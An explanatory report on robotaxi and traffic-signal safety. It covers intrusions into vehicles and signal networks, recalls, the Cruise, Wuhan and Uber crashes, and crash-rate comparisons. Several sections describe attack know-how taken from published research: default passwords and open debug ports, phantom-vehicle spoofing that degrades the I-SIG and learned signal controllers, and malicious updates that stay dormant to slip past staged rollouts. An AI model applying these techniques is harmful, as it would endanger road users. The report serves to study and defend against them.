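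Intrusion detection looks for unusual traffic. Many CAN messages repeat at fixed intervals, so one that normally arrives 100 times a second is suspicious if it suddenly arrives 200 times. How the vehicle responds to suspicious messages matters as much as detecting them. When Valasek and Miller sent false braking messages that contradicted the real ones, the Jeep's brake unit turned off collision prevention. This blocked the forged command but also removed a safety function.

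In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a few cars before the rest. In a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, 1% is 40 cars, which together might drive 400 hours a day. If the update caused a visible error once every 200 hours of driving, the company could expect about two errors on the first day, before the other 3,960 cars had installed it. Malicious code could evade this check by staying inactive until a later date.

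A safe stop that needs no network limits the damage when the other defences fail. The car must store the stopping software on board and use its own sensors to choose where to stop. Ideally, a separate computer would control the stop, so that an intruder in the main driving computer couldn't disable it.

### Could someone seize a whole fleet?

In a letter to seven companies on 3 February 2026, Senator Markey warned that hostile actors could take over overseas assistance centres, "potentially granting them driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in MLex, *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). There seems to be no public record of anyone taking control of a robotaxi fleet.

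Parts of the scenario have happened separately. In the Jeep demonstration, researchers reached a car's steering and brakes over a mobile network, and the Kia and Subaru flaws gave access to very large numbers of cars through a single system. An attack that combined the two in a robotaxi fleet would require a central system that can reach every car, commands or updates that affect driving, and a failure of the cars' onboard checks.

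An attacker seems unlikely to be able to use remote assistance to drive thousands of cars at speed. Waymo says that its staff can't drive its cars remotely at all, and Tesla limits remote driving to 10 mph. These are the companies' own descriptions, though, and an intruder might find a flaw that bypasses the limits. A compromised update system would be a more serious threat, because malicious software could remove the speed limit and the checks that stop a car from following bad advice.

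Stopping a fleet would be much easier than steering it. An intruder who shut down the servers might trigger the safe stop in every car that depended on them, without sending any driving commands. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the Chinese city of Wuhan after a system malfunction with no known attacker. A deliberate shutdown could block roads and delay ambulances in the same way, so cars in a fleet need to be able to move out of traffic on their own when the network fails.

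## Attacks and failures in traffic signal control

Signal networks share several weaknesses with vehicle fleets, including default passwords, equipment that accepts any message it receives, and a single network that reaches many devices. But a signal cabinet contains a conflict monitor, which limits what an attacker who has broken into the controller can do.

### The Michigan signal network

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers got into a working signal network with its owner's permission. The network belonged to a road agency in Michigan, which linked its signals by radio because just under a hundred of them were spread over a large area. The radios didn't encrypt their traffic, and the devices still had their factory usernames and passwords. The researchers used a radio from the same manufacturer to connect to one of the agency's radios from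 more than half a mile away, and reached the controller at another junction. Anyone who got in at one point could send commands to every junction on the network.

The controllers also required no password for remote commands that worked like pressing the buttons on their front panels. The team used these commands to change the lights at a real junction.

An attacker on the network could not turn every light green, because the conflict monitor would override the controller. The monitor stores which greens may show together as wire links on a circuit board. Changing them requires opening the cabinet and moving the wires, which cannot be done over the network. The monitor also overrides the controller if a yellow or red is too short. An intruder at the cabinet could remove the monitor and show green in all directions, but would be in full view of the road.

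The monitor is separate from the controller's software to guard against faults, and this separation also stops attackers. Ghena and colleagues had studied a different kind of device, whose software could override the electronic safety controls.

An intruder can cause a lot of disruption despite the monitor. They can turn every light red, which is a permitted combination, or trip the monitor on purpose. Tripping it at the test junction would leave the main road with flashing yellow and the side road with flashing red until someone came to reset the junction. If each visit took half an hour, resetting 100 junctions would take 50 hours of work. Delays can also be dangerous if drivers lose patience and cross on red, or if an ambulance gets stuck.

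Bad timing is harder to detect, because an intruder could put the signals at neighbouring junctions slightly out of sync and the result would look like poor traffic management. The city of Boston calculated that retiming 60 junctions in one district could save $1.2 million a year, which gives an idea of what deliberately bad timing might cost.

### Flaws in other equipment

More than 40 US states used similar networked systems, according to MIT Technology Review's *Researchers Hack Into Michigan’s Traffic Lights* (2014). The controller's manufacturer told Ghena and colleagues that it had followed the industry standard, and that the standard "does not include security". In August 2014, the US Federal Highway Administration's *Cyber Security Advisory* (2014) alerted transport departments to the findings and repeated known ways to protect the network between control centre and street.

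Earlier that year, Cesar Cerrudo of the security company IOActive (2014) had reported flaws in wireless vehicle detectors. Depending on the junction's settings, false detections could lengthen or shorten a green light, or keep a light red. Some of these detectors are buried under the road surface, so a fix that requires physical access is impractical.

Similar flaws have kept appearing. In 2020, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that a Swarco signal controller had an open debugging port that gave full control without a password. The Michigan controllers also had an open debugging port. In 2023, the agency warned about weak access controls in Econolite's controller software, and in 2024 the researcher Andrew Lemon reported that he could bypass the login on an Intelight controller. These reports show what an intruder could do after reaching a device, but not how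 many devices an outsider can reach, though Ghena and colleagues found several controllers like the Michigan ones on the public internet.

### The crosswalk buttons of April 2025

On 12 April 2025, pedestrians who pressed crosswalk buttons in the Californian cities of Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City heard imitations of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg instead of crossing instructions, according to Mountain View Voice. Intruders had changed the messages at 12 junctions in Palo Alto, according to WDEF's *Crosswalk Buttons Hacked To Sound Like Musk, Zuckerberg*.

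Cities set up these buttons through a phone app that asks for a four-digit code. Hernandez reports in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password* that Caltrans, the state transport department, had never changed the manufacturer's passwords. But the only affected buttons Caltrans operated were in Menlo Park, so its unchanged passwords don't explain how the intruders got into the others. Neither Caltrans nor Redwood City would say how it happened, according to The Almanac.

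The manufacturer, Polara, later limited users to two attempts at the code and let cities switch off the buttons' connectivity. Two guesses at a random four-digit code have a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, but the limit doesn't protect a city that keeps the default code. Intruders later changed the messages on at least two newly installed units in Denver that the city had left on their factory settings, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Hijack Denver Crosswalk Signals*. Bitdefender, a security company, compares the Denver case with the 2025 attacks, which also reached Seattle.

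The reports describe changes to the sound, not the lights, but blind people rely on the sound to know when the walk light is on. LFLegal (2025) quotes Jessie Lorenz, a blind technology professional, who says she uses these signals to cross complex streets safely. The three cities responded by switching off the voice messages, which also removed the help they gave. A false message that it was safe to walk would have been more dangerous than a joke, and the conflict monitor could not have caught it because it checks the lamps, not the sound.

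### A queue that isn't there

An attacker can manipulate a traffic signal without breaking into its controller. Under adaptive control, a false traffic measurement can shift green time from one road to another, and the conflict monitor won't intervene.

Suppose a controller divides 40 seconds of green in each cycle between two roads, in proportion to the number of cars waiting on each. In every cycle, 15 cars arrive on the main road and 5 on the side street, and one car leaves for every two seconds of green. The main road gets 30 seconds and the side street gets 10, which is just enough to clear both queues.

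An attacker then adds 15 phantom cars to the side street. The controller counts 20 cars there and gives the street almost 23 seconds, although its five real cars need only 10 seconds. The table shows the effect on the main road if the phantom cars stay.

| Cycle | Cars waiting | Green time | Cars that leave | Cars left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 17 s | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 22 | 21 s | 10 | 12 |
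| 3 | 27 | 23 s | 11 | 16 |
| 4 | 31 | 24 s | 12 | 19 |
| 5 | 34 | 25 s | 12 | 22 |

The queue grows until 60 cars are waiting at the start of the green. The main road then gets its 30 seconds back, and as many cars leave as arrive.

Many real controllers would limit the damage because actuated control ends the green early when a detector at the stop line has registered no vehicles for several seconds. A controller that plans its timing from predicted arrivals is easier to manipulate.

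### One false report among a hundred cars

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, studied a system of this kind called I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation sponsored. Cars broadcast their position and speed, and a roadside computer estimates when each one will reach the stop line. It then searches for the signal plan $p$ with the lowest total delay:

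$$\min_p \sum_i \big(r_i(p)-a_i\big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the time car $i$ would reach the stop line, and $r_i(p)$ is the time the plan would let it through. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG reduced total delay by 26.6%.

The attacker in the study controls the transmitter of one car, which may be parked nearby. The car signs its messages with a valid certificate but gives a false position and speed. The researchers took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic, typically with about 100 vehicles. For each snapshot, they tried every false arrival time and direction of travel and kept the combination that caused the most delay. With the default settings, a single false report increased total delay in 99.9% of snapshots, by an average of 68.1%.

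One car has this much influence because of a shortcut in the software. The computer must finish planning within the shortest permitted green, usually 5 to 7 seconds, so the developers had it plan only two stages ahead. Each direction then gets only one green in the plan. The software first selects the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then compares their delays. If one car reports that it will arrive very late, the plan extends the green to serve it, and traffic in the other directions has to wait.

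With five stages, the plan can leave the late car for a later green, and the average increase in delay drops to 11.5%. But the developers' roadside computers were too slow to plan five stages. They took more than three seconds to plan even three.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack makes traffic 23.4% worse than it would be without I-SIG. They get this figure by multiplying the 73.4% of delay that remains with I-SIG by 1.681. It is rough because it combines a benefit measured on real roads with the worst attack found in simulated traffic.

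A second weakness appears when fewer than 95% of cars have transmitters and I-SIG has to estimate where the others are. It finds the furthest stopped car reporting its position and assumes that a queue fills the lane up to that point, with one car every 6.56 metres. A false report of a car stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane therefore adds about 30 nonexistent cars to the estimate. Even with five-stage planning, this attack raised total delay by about 34% on average.

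The team also filmed an hour of traffic at a real junction and reproduced it in a simulator. In the simulated attack, cars waiting to turn left overflowed their lanes and blocked the cars going straight. During the jam, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows I-SIG's control logic. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption for the same system. The attacker instead learns a substitute model of that logic and uses it to choose the false data, as an attacker without a camera model's weights might do.

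These attacks took place only in simulation, and few cars send the messages that I-SIG needs. The US government proposed requiring the transmitters in new cars but dropped the plan in 2023. A real-world example comes from the Netherlands, where phone apps send a signal to some traffic lights when a cyclist is approaching. In 2020, Rik van Duijn and Wesley Neelen showed that they could report cyclists who didn't exist and make drivers wait unnecessarily.

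Chen and colleagues suggest faster roadside computers, better estimates of cars without transmitters, and checks against sensors that the road authority controls. Shen, Wan and colleagues develop the third idea in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, comparing vehicle messages with data from roadside sensors and with rules that real traffic follows. A phantom queue should fail such a check if a sensor covers that part of the lane and the attacker cannot also deceive the sensor.

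### Learned signal controllers

I-SIG follows a planning method that engineers wrote. A learned controller instead works out its own method by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Every few seconds it receives the number of cars waiting in each lane, the current lights and the time since they last changed. It then chooses whether to keep the current green or switch to another. A common reward is the negative of the total queue,

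$$R_t=-\sum_i q_i(t)$$

where $q_i(t)$ is the number of cars waiting in lane $i$ at time $t$. During training, the controller learns to make choices that bring the highest total reward over the following minutes.

In the earlier example, 20 waiting cars give a reward of -20, and adding the 15 phantom cars lowers it to -35. A green light can't clear the phantom cars, so the controller may keep giving time to the side street even though the reward doesn't improve as it did in training. If the controller continues to learn after installation, the false counts also corrupt its training. Freezing its weights before installation prevents the corrupted training but not the misallocated green time.

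In 2021, Ao Qu, Yihong Tang and Wei Ma simulated a group of vehicles that learned to send false information to a learned signal controller. The vehicles shortened their own journeys significantly, but the benefit fell as the group grew. This makes sense because the group can gain green time only at the expense of other traffic, and a larger group leaves less other traffic to take it from.

An attacker might also target the cameras that count cars. Patterns like those used on road signs could hide a car from the detector, and a realistic picture of a car could make it detect one that isn't there. A roadside camera doesn't move, so the attacker can prepare a pattern for one viewpoint. But a phantom that appears for a single frame should have little effect on a controller that averages its counts over several seconds. Because of these differences, we can't apply the success rates for cameras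 on cars to signal cameras without new tests.

"AI traffic lights" in live use vary widely. Surtrac, which started in Pittsburgh in 2012, uses detectors to plan green times in real time, with a scheduling method rather than a learned controller. Google's Green Light uses driving data to recommend new timings, which city engineers review before applying them. False data could affect a recommendation but could not change a light directly. VivaCity has tried learned control at junctions in Greater Manchester. Researchers still test most learned controllers, and attacks on them, in simulators.

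### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Robotaxis also have to cope when signals stop working altogether. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo robotaxis stopped at the dark junctions and others in the middle of them.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes a car sent remote assistance staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that these requests rose well above the usual number at about 5 p.m. and that answers slowed. Waymo suspended its ride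 service at about 5:55 p.m.

Waits can grow long even when requests arrive only slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose 70 staff each take 30 seconds per request, so they answer 140 a minute. If cars send 160 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 300 cars after 15 minutes. A new request will then wait more than two minutes. The waiting cars also block traffic, which can cause other robotaxis to ask for help. An intruder who tripped conflict monitors across a city might cause a similar surge, although flashing red is a clearer instruction than a dark signal.

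Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both misreport this count of stops as more than 1,500 robotaxis. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

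*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on two calls. Seven reports described Waymo cars blocking public transit vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The agency believes many incidents went unreported because staff were too busy.

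Waymo's explanation doesn't account for all of the problems. One of its cars was in the firefighters' way at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests. Emergency dispatchers also had trouble reaching the company. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The surge may have made this worse, but the hotline had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response.

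Suspending rides didn't clear the streets quickly either. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Some robotaxis were blocking others, as Stanford CIS points out, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

The power cut was a common-mode failure. It darkened the signals and disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had begun sending cars back to its depot at about 3 p.m. because some of its own facilities had lost power. Its filing doesn't mention lost mobile connections as a cause of the stops, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

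A sudden rise in requests from Waymo's cars about dead signals now triggers an alert. Waymo can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests for a person's confirmation. This should reduce the number of blocked junctions. But the cars will make more of these decisions without confirmation, and a car that misjudges whose turn it is could cause a collision instead of a delay.

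The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet, joint exercises with local agencies, and data on where and for how long cars stop. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address. That is hard to accept after an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. The city can't fully assess the problem without the data on stopped cars. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

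KQED reports that at the hearing Waymo also would not commit to connecting its software to the city's messages telling cars to avoid an area. A state law passed in 2024 gave robotaxi companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds.

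## Software failures with no attacker

Nobody attacked the Waymo cars that blocked San Francisco's junctions during the power cut, and there is no sign that any part broke. Many of the other failures that companies have had to explain are similar. In the United States, much of the evidence comes from recalls. A company that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, even if a software update fixes it remotely. NHTSA publishes these reports, which give the companies' own accounts of what went wrong.

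### Wrong and missing rules

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software is also designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. The software could wrongly determine that a waiting car was in the bus's way and drive it past the bus to clear the road.

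Waymo had previously used the rule about priority vehicles without this problem. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicted the behavior of other road users. A test of the prediction stage alone could have missed the fault, because the change caused errors in the planning stage.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and Waymo's first known case followed on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and the company corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, listed 19 illegal passes, one of them moments after a student had crossed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The totals differ partly because police don't issue a citation for every pass. The correction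 didn't remove every cause of illegal passes, since the Waymo car that passed a school bus on a remote worker's wrong advice did so in January 2026.

Waymo's recall over flooded roads involved a simpler error. On faster roads, the software could respond to water that the car might not be able to cross by slowing instead of stopping. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected such water on a 40 mph road in San Antonio, slowed down and kept going (location from The Next Web, *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road*, 2026).

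The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and the affected software dated back to March 2022, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo shrank the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when and where they were likely to flood. This protects a car only if Waymo anticipates the flood. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

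On 20 June 2026, an empty car run by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas, The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports. The smoke hid the emergency scene, and nobody had yet put out traffic cones. The car braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Zoox recalled all 105 of its driverless vehicles, saying in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke and that this was its only such event. The Star's *Zoox recalls robotaxis after incident at smoky scene of fire* (2026) reports that Zoox released a software update for all of the vehicles.

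These gaps are hard to find in advance because the situations are rare. A company can write a rule for smoke after a car drives into it, but it can't easily list the other rules that are missing. In July, Waymo filed another recall over cars driving at speed in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). That month, the top US vehicle-safety official also described a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency workers (Reuters, *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke*, 2026).

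### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked too late, ran over her and stopped. It then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm hired to investigate the crash, later found that the software had identified the woman as a pedestrian but began tracking her only intermittently around the time the other car hit her. When the robotaxi struck her, its collision detector wrongly classified the impact as a hit on the side of the car.

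Because of that error, the car began to pull over with the woman underneath. The system was designed to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling out of traffic after a collision it classified as minor. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them. The car stopped when it registered abnormal wheel movement, but it had not detected that it was dragging someone.

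A human driver who saw a person fall in front of the car, felt a bump and then couldn't see her would suspect she was underneath. Cruise's software had most of this evidence but did not combine it. A more cautious rule would keep the car still whenever the software loses track of a pedestrian close to the car at about the time of an impact. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they responded after a collision.

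Cruise's conduct after the crash did as much damage as the software. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials on 3 October, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired. Staff played video of the crash at these meetings, but internet problems interrupted it at some, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The law firm blamed poor leadership and hostility towards regulators, but did not find that staff had intended to deceive them.

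California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A year later, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. NHTSA imposed a separate penalty of $1.5 million. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is hard braking for an obstacle that doesn't exist or poses no danger. It can happen in robotaxis and in ordinary cars with driver assistance. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Owners said their cars had slowed sharply without warning, sometimes several times in one drive.

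Complaints like these rarely reveal a cause, but a Tesla recall from October 2021 does. Tesla had sent owners a new test version of its driver-assistance software. In some cars, two computer chips stopped communicating properly after the car woke from a low-power state. The neural networks that processed the camera video then ran less regularly and produced false speeds for nearby vehicles, which caused some cars to give collision warnings or activate automatic emergency braking. Owners noticed within hours, and Tesla withdrew the version and sent a corrected one about two days later. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes.

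False alarms in an automated driving system can injure the people on board even without a collision. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported injuries to test drivers that it had found in records from the US workplace-safety regulator. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) puts the total at 24 or more over 2024 and 2025. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from hard braking, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after a vehicle braked for unexplained reasons.

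Some of these injuries had causes other than phantom braking. In at least two other Waymo cases, the car braked hard for no clear reason. Zoox drivers described braking for road debris that wasn't there, and stops that occurred when an internal problem shut down the whole automated system. Zoox pointed out that braking for a real hazard can also cause whiplash. Both companies noted that their test fleets drive millions of miles. The records show that the problem exists, but its frequency can't be determined without matching mileage for the injured drivers' fleets.

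Software failures can also hurt other road users. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in 2025 over unexpected hard braking, after motorcyclists rear-ended two of its test cars.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer said 100 or more cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports that Baidu had more than 1,000 cars there. If that is right, up to a tenth of the local fleet stopped.

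Police reported no injuries, but some cars had stopped on ring roads and elevated highways, where other drivers rear-ended several of them. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step into traffic. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in about five minutes, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). After ten minutes without help, the passenger reached customer service, which blamed a network fault. Other passengers waited nearly two hours.

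Police called the cause a "system failure". NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters for an official investigation's preliminary finding that Baidu engineers ordered moving cars to stop where they were so that the engineers could collect data. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) instead says, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's servers, which triggered a safe stop.

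The engineers' command is the better-supported explanation because that account reportedly comes from the investigation, but the evidence is second-hand. Customer service mentioned a network fault, which fits the other account. Both could be partly true if the command disrupted the connection. FintecDaily reports that Baidu had resumed service in some outer districts in August but had not published a cause by early September.

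In either case, this was a common-mode failure. It also shows how hard it is to define a minimal risk condition. The Cruise car should have stayed still instead of pulling over, while the Wuhan cars stopped in traffic and should have moved out of it if they could. No single default would have been right in both cities, so a car needs to assess its surroundings before choosing how to stop.

### Where the bugs are

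Companies publish little about their ordinary programming errors, so researchers have studied open-source driving systems instead. In 2020, Joshua Garcia and colleagues examined 499 bugs that developers had fixed in two such systems, Apollo and Autoware, and sorted them by 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components. The most common causes were incorrectly implemented algorithms and wrong configuration. A configuration error can be as small as a wrong mounting angle for a sensor. Planning had over a quarter of the bugs, more than any other component.

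Yuntianyi Chen, Garcia and others collected 1,331 bug fixes from the same two projects for a 2025 study of how developers repaired the software. Many of the common repairs again involved path planning, configuration and the flow of data between parts of the program. They also found that some kinds of bug kept coming back.

These counts don't show which bugs are most dangerous. A typing error that stops the software from starting counts as much as one that makes a car ignore a pedestrian, and developers will find more bugs in the code they work on most. The counts also don't cover situations that nobody planned for. Still, both the bug studies and the Waymo recalls suggest that companies shouldn't limit their testing to perception.

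### How updates spread faults and repairs

A robotaxi company can correct every car it owns in days, whereas one human driver learning to wait for a school bus doesn't improve other drivers. Waymo's November update took 12 days, but its August release had spread the fault through the fleet in the same way.

A staged rollout will catch frequent faults but not rare ones. Waymo's fleet received 12 citations over about 50 days, or one for every 12,800 days of driving by a single car. A trial on 1% of the fleet, about 31 cars, would therefore have taken more than a year to produce one citation on average. Citations undercount the errors, and a trial in Austin during school hours would have found the problem sooner, but Waymo would have needed a reason to choose that place and time.

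Simulation can help because engineers can replay thousands of recorded encounters with school buses through the new software, though this works best for situations the company has already recorded. The replay has to run the complete system, since the August fault arose from both a change in prediction and an older rule in planning.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Recalls and single crashes show how robotaxis fail but not whether they crash more often than people do. The most useful recent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. It compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas from 2021 to 2024. The driverless cars covered about 50 million miles, and the human drivers about 222 billion.

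The main difficulty is that robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even injury crashes to the police. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only the crashes a reasonable person would have reported, along with doubtful cases. For Waymo's driverless cars, this left 64 of 372 crashes. The table shows crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo did not yet use without a driver.

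| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result means little because it rests on only two Waymo crashes. The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure runs from 60% to 75% lower. The overall figure doesn't depend much on where Waymo drives, since Waymo's rate is still about 67% lower when each city's human rate is weighted by Waymo's mileage there.

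The result depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes to exclude. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. The difference would disappear if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 minor crashes. That seems unlikely, because only 16% of the crashes they excluded across all companies had any recorded police involvement. But companies had redacted parts of nearly all the reports, which made some crashes hard to judge.

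Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than the human average. Part of the gap exists because nearly half of its cars in the 64 crashes were empty, leaving fewer people to injure. Waymo also seems to drive more on slow streets. About 48% of its crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and the study had no mileage data to adjust for this. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't show that Waymo drives better than a careful person.

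The study also gives some evidence on phantom braking. If Waymo's cars often braked for no reason, other drivers should hit them from behind more often. The rate of such crashes was 40% lower than for human drivers, but with only 13 cases, the true rate could be from 65% lower to 3% higher.

Fatal crashes are too rare for this comparison. Waymo had none in the study, but at the human rate it would have had only about 1.1 in 50 million miles. Even a system exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have had a one in three chance of recording none. If a system drives $n$ million miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper limit on its rate is approximately

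$$\lambda_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

per million miles. To show that its rate was below the human one of 0.022, Waymo would need about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Strictly, those miles should all be on the same software, because an update can introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. This uncertainty is a good reason to accept the view of Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, that we don't know yet, at least for deaths. It is a weaker objection to the findings on crashes in general.

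The data also end in December 2024, before the school-bus fault and before Waymo carried the public on freeways. More recent figures come mainly from Waymo, which reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure amounts to 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of 50. Like the insurers' study, these results favor Waymo, but the company has a commercial interest in them. The insurers' study isn't completely independent either, because it relies on mileage figures that Waymo chose to publish.

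Understanding AI's article *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* individually reviews 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and attributes many of them to serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo's own mistakes almost always involved excessive caution, such as stopping on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

None of this applies to other companies, most of which publish too little mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Electrek estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crash once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers, according to Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem*. The estimate is based on only 14 crashes over about 800,000 miles. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but it might be due to differences in what counts as a crash.

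## The 2018 Uber crash: what the automated system did

The automated driving system in the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg detected her more than five seconds before the car hit her. It then misjudged where she was going until only hard braking could help, and its design ruled out hard braking at that point. Nobody attacked the vehicle, and there is no sign that any part of it broke. The *Preliminary Report* of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, states that the recorded data showed no faults or diagnostic messages.

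The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes a Volvo XC90 with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The car was on an 11.2-mile test loop that Uber had mapped and its cars had driven about 50,000 times. Uber allowed testing there at night and at up to 45 mph, so the crash happened inside the system's operational design domain. The road was dry and had street lights. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was in the right-hand lane when Herzberg, pushing a bicycle, began to cross from the left where there was no crosswalk.

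### The last six seconds

The table shows how the software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go. "Other" was its label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Not moving |
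| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternates between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking held back |
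| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; hold ends, alert sounds, car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Safety driver takes the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. It had slowed by then only because its route included a right turn at the next junction. It had planned that slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact, and not in response to her. The safety driver had been looking down until about a second before impact and braked only after the collision.

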